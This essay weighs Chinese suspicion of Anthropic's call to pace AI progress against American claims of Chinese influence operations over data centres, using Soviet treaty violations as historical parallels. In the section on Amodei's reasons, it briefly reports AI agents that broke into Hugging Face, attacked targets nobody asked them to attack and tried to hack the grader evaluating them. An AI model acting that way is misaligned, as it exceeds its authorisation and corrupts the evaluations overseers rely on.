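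A government could want influence and better chips, and sign unenforceable agreements, without planning to slow American AI labs.

### "The only one that is happy about it"

In 2026 American politicians extended the charge from diplomacy to a domestic quarrel over data centres. On 14 September, days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (Reuters, *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He had made the same point two weeks earlier (Christoph, *Trump Tears Into Data Center Skeptics*, 2026).

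Trump's post described China as happy about the backlash but did not accuse it of running the conspiracy. He went a little further in an interview with Laura Ingraham, saying that "a lot of people" called the backlash Chinese public relations. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made the accusation outright, calling the opposition a "Chinese psyop", or psychological operation. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* reports both remarks.

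China may well benefit from American restrictions on data centres. Sunnucks reports in *Advantage China?* that American voters approved 40 local moratoriums and other restrictions on data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections. One executive told Sunnucks that every month of American delay was a relative gain for China. Another thought it was too early to call the election a Chinese victory, since China's progress still depends on hardware, electricity, capital and customers.

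OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to stir up the opposition. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. Writing in Chinese, the users asked for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They then posted these on X, alongside links to real news stories, from accounts that were probably fake. OpenAI also banned a second group that had produced cartoons against American tariffs and technological dominance, but it could not establish who employed them.

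Hardly anyone responded to the posts. OpenAI's investigators put the activity in the lowest category on their scale for how far an influence operation spreads. OpenAI has a stake in the matter because it needs data centres, and because accounts that were probably fake and linked to the second group had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. But that stake gave it little reason to play down the campaign's success, so its verdict is believable. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China accuses the Communist Party of exploiting American openness but also notes that the campaigns won no authentic engagement.

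Other investigators have found similar activity. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that X said in August it had identified 200,000 accounts in suspected Chinese influence operations, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes coordinated campaigns from both Russia and China, alongside local opposition that its researchers considered genuine.

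This kind of campaign has a precedent. In 2022 a Chinese network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian mining company, over a rare earths plant it planned to build in Texas. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both concluded that the aim was to damage a competitor. So it is quite believable that somebody in China wanted to obstruct American data centres.

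In the Heritage Foundation commentary *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, Owen (2026) adds that Beijing generously subsidises data centres at home while people linked to the Party amplify critics of data centres in America. The House committee of 1951 made a similar complaint about organisers who urged only the scientists in capitalist countries to refuse weapons work. The double standard would be good evidence that leaders in Beijing wanted to slow American AI if they had ordered the campaign, but OpenAI traced its clearest case only as far as a contractor for provincial governments.

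The larger claims are much weaker. Many Republicans rely on two reports by Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that studies cryptocurrency. Lyman blamed opposition to data centres on Chinese state media, groups connected to a wealthy American socialist in Shanghai, and two European billionaires. Popular Information checked his examples and found that one Chinese state television video had drawn only about 1,200 views. More than 500 American jurisdictions had banned or restricted data centres, and Lyman's report showed that the socialist party he blamed was active in 11 of them. Lyman conceded that much of the opposition was "indisputably authentic".

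Kevin O'Leary, who is investing in a giant data centre in Utah, accused a local nonprofit of working for the Chinese government. Its staff said he had claimed it was receiving millions of dollars from the Communist Party. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a story by the American public radio network NPR republished by KERA News, reported that the nonprofit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much."

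*I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls in which registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre built nearby, but 71 per cent were opposed by the following May. A few hundred accounts with hardly any readers could not have changed so many minds. Masley, a blogger with little sympathy for the protesters, attributes the shift to American media coverage, social media and ordinary disputes over land.

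The covert posts also had little in common with China's AI safety diplomacy. Their writers complained about electricity bills and the strain on the power grid, and in the published examples they do not mention loss of control or call for international rules.

One event does connect the two. In April 2026 Sanders held a public discussion with four experts on AI safety and the need for international cooperation. Two of the experts were Chinese professors, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Lyman told WIRED for *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) that the event was "such an obvious psyop", and in his report he described the pair as officials tied to the Chinese government who had come to advise Americans on slowing down. The tie is real, since Xue has chaired a committee that advises the government on AI governance. But both men are well-known AI experts, and they spoke openly under their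 own names. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to WIRED that American and Chinese officials and experts had previously held high-level discussions on other pressing problems.

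## Why do Chinese officials and scholars distrust Western warnings about AI?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower progress and also explained how to slow China more. This gives Chinese critics of American warnings stronger evidence than Americans have when they accuse China of trying to slow them down, because those Americans cannot quote a Chinese official asking for a slowdown.

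### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. That incident led to his warning about a swarm taking over the internet. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about these dangers. By 2026 they were strong enough to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

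Amodei's plan has three steps, not necessarily in order. First, leading AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, with roughly an employee's access, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He also thought a coordinated slowdown was possible without American developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

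To protect that lead, Amodei also asked Washington to keep the export controls and to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that he wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He believed that if governments and companies did all this well, it would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. Chinese readers could find that sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reprinted from the Global Times.

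He had wanted these measures before he wanted a slowdown. In a letter of July 2026, he called for bans on selling powerful chips to Chinese AI companies and on large-scale distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. He wrote that his primary concern was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Anthropic hopes for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to one of its policy papers.

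The day after the September essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. He also compared the rivalry to the nuclear arms race (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He thought Washington and Beijing should at least agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

### Officials and newspapers

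The Global Times, a newspaper, called the plan a Cold War script, though the headline above Stan's report attributes the phrase to Beijing. Its editors wrote on 13 September that Amodei's real agenda was to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial at length. The editors added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. They may have believed this or just found it convenient to say, but they did not mock the danger.

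The Foreign Ministry's reply on Monday was much shorter. Asked about the essay, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke about fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition, and said that all parties should work together. Reporters disagreed about which fear he meant: Forlini thought he was dismissing the American debate about AI's dangers, while The Korea Times thought he was objecting to what Amodei had written about China. The second reading seems more likely, because Guo also mentioned confrontation and competition, which have little to do with whether a machine might escape control.

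His ministry had used similar language before the essay appeared. In July a journalist asked about a claim in The Economist that China's open-source AI was a trap, and another spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China opposed drawing ideological lines and "conducting technological blockade" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). So the September answer was probably a standing position that officials would have applied to almost any American proposal that came with chip controls.

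While Amodei was asking America's government to keep its best chips and models out of Chinese hands, Xi was offering to share AI with much of the developing world. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi that weekend, he proposed an initiative for open-source and inclusive AI. Guo opened the same Monday briefing with an account of the trip. According to the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, China would take the lead in setting up an open-source AI community for the group's members.

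Reports differ on what the Commerce Ministry was responding to. Stan reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Korea Times links the ministry's complaint about an American monopoly to a warning about distillation that American security agencies had issued a few days earlier. If The Korea Times is right, the ministry was answering the American government rather than a company executive.

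The most senior official to write about AI that weekend was Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security. The Korea Times reports that his essay appeared on social media on Saturday, while TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, a Polish report, says it appeared in the state journal China Cyberspace on Sunday. Either way, it was probably not a reply to Amodei, since a minister is unlikely to write and publish such an essay overnight. Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. He warned that "hostile forces" were using AI for propaganda against China, and that foreign spies were using it to collect state secrets and personal data.

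He also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of AI that people were using as weapons. In the passages that foreign reporters quoted, he worried about enemies with powerful AI, much as Stalin had worried about enemies with atomic bombs. As the minister responsible for catching spies, he saw Claude as a weapon, which helps to explain why Beijing had so little trust in a warning from the company that built it.

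### The case against the messenger

The Global Times report that People's Daily reprinted quotes three Chinese commentators, whose remarks supply most of the argument behind the editorial. They can't be taken as a sample of Chinese opinion, because a state newspaper chose them, but they make different points, and some are good.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term financial reasons to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Governments then give it more attention, new competitors find it harder to enter the business, and investors value it more highly. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, said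 Chinese open-source models are cheap and getting better, and that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American technology to protect Anthropic's advantage.

Many Americans say the same. The Global Times quoted Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor who thought Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. It also drew on The Atlantic, but less fairly, because the magazine was describing what sceptics would say about the essay.

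Anthropic and OpenAI had a real commercial motive, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But shares in AI companies fell after the warnings that month, as TVN24 noted, which is evidence against the theory that frightening people is good for business. Amodei has also denied wanting a ban on open-weight models, and in his July letter he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A company can profit from a true warning, so the commercial motive gives Chinese readers a reason to check the claim but doesn't show that it is false.

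American companies have given Chinese observers other reasons for distrust. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the advertisement and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay against safety regulation, called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. Although Andreessen wanted fewer rules and Amodei wants more, both cite the danger from China, so the two sides of the American debate may sound similar to someone in Beijing.

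### Would pacing keep China behind?

Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecommunications policy, called Amodei's position contradictory, hostile and groundless. Xiang said that Amodei admits a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict the chips, computing power and models that China can use, and openly hopes to widen the American lead.

His objection reflects an old fear that if both sides slow down equally, the side that is ahead will stay ahead. China's leaders rejected the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests for a similar reason.

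An estimate in the American newsletter ChinaTalk suggests that the fear is sensible. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese developers follow partly through distillation. They also save computing power by using methods that American laboratories have already proved, and they pick up ideas from published research and gossip.

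If American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months to test it, the Chinese laboratories that follow them would have to wait about six months longer for something to copy. The gap between the two might hardly change, or might even grow.

A limit on computing power would shrink the American lead, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Each step forward in AI takes several times more computing power than the last. If it took ten times more, a laboratory that gave up half its chips would fall back by less than a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably still stay ahead, and offers this as encouragement to American regulators. A Chinese official reading the same figures would notice that the Americans can slow down and keep their lead.

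Amodei's plan would go further, because it combines slower progress in America with measures that make it harder for China to follow. If those measures worked perfectly, China would be 13 or 14 months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate, just inside the range Anthropic hopes for in its policy paper. They would not, since no government can stop people from reading published research. But the arithmetic supports Xiang's main point that China would slow down and fall further behind under this plan.

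Some critics also see a pattern in the timing. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the essay came at a convenient time, as the gap between Chinese and American models was shrinking. A broader version of his suspicion is that Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when it is large.

Recent history does not fit this very well. Vance spoke against regulation in Paris only a month after DeepSeek's R1 made the American lead look small, and in November 2026 Washington tightened its chip rules and talked about safety in the same week. American policy on AI safety seems to have depended more on who was president than on the size of the lead.

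### Chinese people who worry about AI too

Someone can distrust Amodei and still fear AI. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that went viral in China. Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently on chips, and he expects AI to match him at this within six months or a year. He carries on because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, a situation he called a "cruel arms race".

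Liu most fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent that, and he especially dislikes the prospect of Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced systems. He wants to supply the most capable AI to everybody, openly and cheaply. Amodei wants the strongest systems to stay with developers whom outsiders can inspect and democratic governments can regulate. Liu's remedy could increase the risk that AI escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon, while Amodei's could increase the risk of a monopoly. They disagree about which danger to put first, and better evidence of each other's sincerity would not resolve that.

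Other Chinese experts, including Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, the professors who joined Senator Sanders's discussion, hold views closer to the Western concern. In July, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, TVN24 reported. The consultant Paul Triolo told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about the safety of frontier models. Triolo also thought any agreement was a long way off, because the two governments had not yet settled basic questions such as which models to test and how.

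### How much of the suspicion holds up

Amodei has written that he wants to slow Chinese AI, so his critics in Beijing hardly need to infer it. Their charge of containment is accurate as far as it concerns chips and models. But the Global Times exaggerates when it accuses him of wanting to exclude China from AI governance altogether, since he considers China's cooperation necessary for a global slowdown and has suggested at least one agreement to begin with.

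This does not show that Amodei's fear of AI is a pretext. He had been asking openly for chip controls for months, and many people in Washington already agreed with him, so he did not need to invent a danger to justify them. The two halves of his essay are also more consistent than Xiang allows. An American who fears both uncontrolled AI and Chinese military dominance will want American laboratories to slow down without letting China overtake them. On this view, the controls give the laboratories time for safety work, though a Chinese leader would still have little reason to like the plan.

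Anthropic has also accepted some inconvenience itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel from November, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun working with the company, and he proposes legislation to limit how fast AI systems can build their own successors. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though a sceptic may discount this because he is assessing his own company. The evaluators are harder to explain as a move against China, because their presence in Anthropic's offices does not slow Chinese laboratories.

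The suspicion is weakest when people extend it from one executive to the United States. By Stan's account, the Commerce Ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. But the White House was contemptuous. Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at an event. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress." If American warnings about AI were a government scheme to slow China, the president would presumably have expressed concern too.

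His administration was not following Amodei's advice on China very closely either. It kept its controls on the most advanced chips but was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200s, powerful older chips that Beijing had mostly avoided to develop its own industry. By mid-September, according to NDTV, the administration had not imposed sanctions on the companies it accused of distillation or taken tougher steps against smuggling in Southeast Asia. One reason was that China could retaliate by cutting off rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

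Two months later, a suspicious reader in Beijing had somewhat more evidence. Washington had still not slowed American AI labs, but it had restricted remote access to chips, as Amodei had asked. It had also backed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord with the leading companies and set up the incident channel with China, and Amodei welcomed both steps.

Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that the obvious question for Beijing was what its help with safety would consist of if the United States wanted that help while denying China the best chips. In his November essay, Amodei still asked Washington to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

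## Which Soviet peace proposals and pledges hid something?

Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union signed arms agreements and broke them. It broke two treaties that it publicly praised, and it ended a pause in nuclear testing after secretly preparing to resume. But Americans who thought the Soviets were behind the American nuclear freeze movement were mostly wrong.

### The germ weapons treaty

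In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. Britain was proposing a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then settled the wording with the Americans. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. In April 1972 they signed the result, the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

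A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet germ weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg, co-author of the fullest history of the programme, gave this account to Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites. Seven or eight of its plants were held in reserve and could together have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Much of the research took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as a civilian organisation.

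The treaty helped Moscow hide a programme that no inspector could visit. The Americans had already decided to disarm, so Moscow did not trick them into it with the treaty.

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Leitenberg's co-author Zilinskas (2016) writes that the chief promoter of the expansion was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko on it and banned ordinary genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up in genetic engineering. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists nearly all named him as the man who had won over the leadership,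 and several thought he had no personal interest in weapons. If they were right, the largest germ weapons programme in history began partly as a way to fund genetics research.

### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance workers at a military plant there, Compound 19, had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first rumours that October. American analysts then went back over their satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

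Some of the best-informed people outside government did not believe Washington's accusations. The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, but he doubted it. In 1988 he called the Soviet story "completely plausible". That September, the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) criticized Washington for repeating accusations whose evidence was "largely discredited".

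The sceptics had reasons for doubt. The same officials had accused Moscow's allies in Southeast Asia of spraying a poison called yellow rain, a charge that turned out to be unsubstantiated. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak had noticed nothing unusual, and Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to meetings in the United States that seemed to fit the meat story. When Meselson reached the city in 1992 and 1993, he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found nearly all of them inside a narrow strip downwind from Compound 19. He published the finding in 1994 and conceded that the outbreak had come from a leak there, though he still thought the leak was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

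By then the Russian government had confessed. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 epidemic, told a Moscow newspaper that the KGB had privately admitted the military was responsible for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992). He said he had complained to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who told the defence minister to close the laboratories, but the military moved them to another region. Later that year, The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported, a deputy foreign minister admitted that banned work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992.

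The confession came only after a defector had made denial difficult. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the Kremlin papers on what followed. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict Moscow's claims that it had never had biological weapons, and the diplomats backed down. That August Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told his American counterpart, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

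The papers also show officials deceiving each other. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, misled Mikhail Gorbachev in a letter that gave a selective history of the programme. Hoffman thinks it is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before that letter, but Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives that Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to President Bush. In either case, a foreign government could not have judged Soviet compliance by the sincerity of the official it was dealing with.

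### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating too?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories, and all of them had attended KGB briefings that described an American germ weapons programme and the need to match it. Some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was being converted into a cancer laboratory, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

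American publications made the suspicion more plausible. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. A Soviet journal would normally have run such an article only if the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably assumed the same about the American one.

Worse, the American government had itself encouraged the belief that its germ programme continued in secret. The FBI and the US Army were feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told the Soviets that a secret germ programme continued. The White House and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

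Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did, and Leitenberg's own statements seem to conflict. He and Zilinskas wrote in a 2012 book that false beliefs about American anthrax may have led to the "massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and the Central Committee papers he had seen, dating from 1986 onwards, never mention it. Both claims could be true if the deception affected how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they violated the treaty.

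Zilinskas adds that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over, but routinely exaggerated American strength to help the generals get money. So the fear was probably real among many of the people who made the weapons, but doubtful among those who gave the orders. If Soviet leaders had truly suspected American cheating, they could also have asked for inspections, but Soviet negotiators had helped to keep inspections out of the treaty.

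### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. No treaty bound them, and each government's announcement was different. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, who had just proposed to the United Nations that every country disarm completely, said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did.

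France had not joined the pause in nuclear testing. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Soviet spokesmen protested that a member of NATO was testing while the Soviet Union held back. The complaint had some merit, but neither the American nor the British government could have ordered President de Gaulle to stop.

On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb of the new series two days later. The series went on into the autumn and included a blast of about 50 megatons, the most powerful ever set off. Preparations must have begun before the announcement. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, when Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected in a note. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva in the meantime.

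American intelligence officers gave their first considered opinion a week after the announcement, in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (Office of the Historian, State Department). They thought that Soviet military demands for testing had been growing, and that Moscow had shown no interest in a test ban since early spring. They also thought Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame. That expectation was reasonable, because officials had been pressing both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the pause so that they could test small battlefield weapons (Burr and Montford, 2003).

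Kennedy's White House said the Soviet decision was unilateral and blocked the way to a treaty. Kennedy offered to ban all tests that produced fallout. When Moscow did not accept, he resumed underground testing in mid-September.

Moscow broke its word, since the Western nuclear powers that had joined the pause had not tested. But the pause had been fragile from the start. Both sides had generals who wanted to test, and each government could gain from waiting for the other to go first. In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that a free country cannot keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby for an experiment that may never happen, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The Soviet Union, which could assign scientists wherever it liked, was better placed to break out of one. This episode is the best Cold War evidence for Dodge and Hochberg's worry about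 an informal AI pause, and it holds even if neither side lied about what it feared.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. It allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior might also help to guide interceptors. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, almost 3,000 miles from the border it faced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

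At the time, Soviet diplomats were defending the same treaty against President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They knew their position was weak. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, conceded in an internal memo that the radar was a violation. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, published Katayev's memo with others from the same files. One of these, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), dates from November 1987 and was signed by the five most senior arms control officials, including Shevardnadze. The signatories put "violations" in quotation marks, as Americans had once done with "peace", and complained about a new American radar in Greenland.

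Soviet negotiators also offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for an agreed period, which would have restrained Reagan's planned missile shield. They also suggested turning the radar into an international space centre. Washington refused to make concessions in return for the removal of a radar that the treaty prohibited.

In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, a structure the size of the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memo. Demolition began the following spring.

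The Americans were right about the violation, but some wrongly suspected that the radar was there to guide interceptors. It was for early warning. The Soviet Union needed it to fill a gap in its coverage and put it in the wrong place because the site was cheaper to build on and closer to transport. CIA analysts had worked this out by June 1986, though the agency did not release their report until 2000.

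This signature had some value because the treaty contained a rule that a satellite could check. The United States caught the breach while the radar was still unfinished and could insist on a definite remedy, though getting it took six years. Satellites would not have been much use in enforcing an equally clear rule in the Biological Weapons Convention, because a laboratory growing anthrax looks from above like one making vaccines.

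Soviet secrecy sometimes hid weakness. In the 1980s the Pentagon claimed that the Soviets had two lasers at Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan, that could attack satellites. In February 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site. Central Committee staff advised against it because the visitors would realise how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took a group there in 1989, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers no stronger than ordinary industrial ones and described the place as "sort of a relic".

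### The American freeze movement

The freeze movement was American. Its founding text was a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher in Massachusetts, for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. Churches and town meetings took up the proposal. In June 1982 close to a million people marched in New York, and that autumn freeze resolutions passed in most of the states that voted on them.

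In October 1982, President Reagan told veterans in Ohio that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the nuclear freeze. In November he said that foreign agents had helped instigate the movement and keep it going. He relied partly on an article in Reader's Digest.

The House intelligence committee had already heard testimony on the subject in July, which it published in December. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of counter-intelligence, said the Soviets were certainly trying to influence the movement. They worked through the American Communist Party and the US Peace Council, the local branch of the World Peace Council, which had grown out of the Stockholm Appeal campaign. But he did not believe they had gained a dominant role or directly controlled the movement. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced no evidence that Moscow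 directed it. The FBI reached the same conclusion in a longer report that it released in March 1983.

Reagan was right that there were Soviet agents and that they wanted the movement to succeed, but he was wrong to treat their interest as the cause. A foreign government can exploit a movement with only some money and a few loyal members on its committees. It has created the movement only if it supplied something without which the movement would not have existed, and it controls the movement only if it can change its demands or call it off. Nobody showed that Moscow had created or could control the movement in Massachusetts or Vermont. The same test applies to the Chinese accounts that posted about American data centres.

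The freeze might still have suited the Soviet Union. In 1981, Brezhnev had proposed freezing medium-range missiles in Europe when Soviet missiles were already in place and NATO's new ones had not arrived. Reagan argued that a general freeze would lock in such Soviet advantages. This argument was better than the one about agents because it addressed the terms of the proposal.

The Soviet government supported mass peace movements only where it could not be their target. In June 1982 a few Muscovites founded an independent peace group that asked the Soviet and American governments to build trust. The police harassed its members, and in August the authorities confined one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, to a psychiatric hospital for a month.

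### Did the Soviets fake their fear?

Most Soviet peace proposals and pledges did not hide anything. Soviet leaders feared a missile attack enough to spend a fortune on a radar that would warn them of one, and they broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to close a gap in that warning. The generals who demanded new nuclear tests in 1961 knew they were behind the United States.

Brezhnev led the Soviet Union when it signed and broke both treaties. Andrian Danilevich, a senior General Staff officer, recalled that Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But Zilinskas cites a report that Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that Communists would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and get hold of their technology. Meanwhile they would build up their forces and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. If both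 accounts are accurate, he dreaded nuclear war and used the relaxation of tension as a tactic. His dread may have made the cheating easier. Danilevich said Brezhnev hated thinking about military questions and so left them to the defence ministry, whose General Staff ran the germ weapons programme.

Germ weapons fit this pattern least well. Soviet leaders had some reason to fear the American biological weapons program, but they had better reason to fear their own, which had killed people in an accident at Sverdlovsk. A shared danger of that kind should make a government want a ban to work, but they lied about the accident and built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy head, developed a strain there that was three times as lethal.

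## Which dismissed Soviet offers later looked serious?

Mikhail Gorbachev offered to scrap missiles and shrink his army, and he did both, while the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat was breeding deadlier anthrax. Many American officials took years to believe him. Earlier officials had also rejected Soviet offers in 1953 and 1955, and historians still argue about whether they missed a chance to calm the Cold War.

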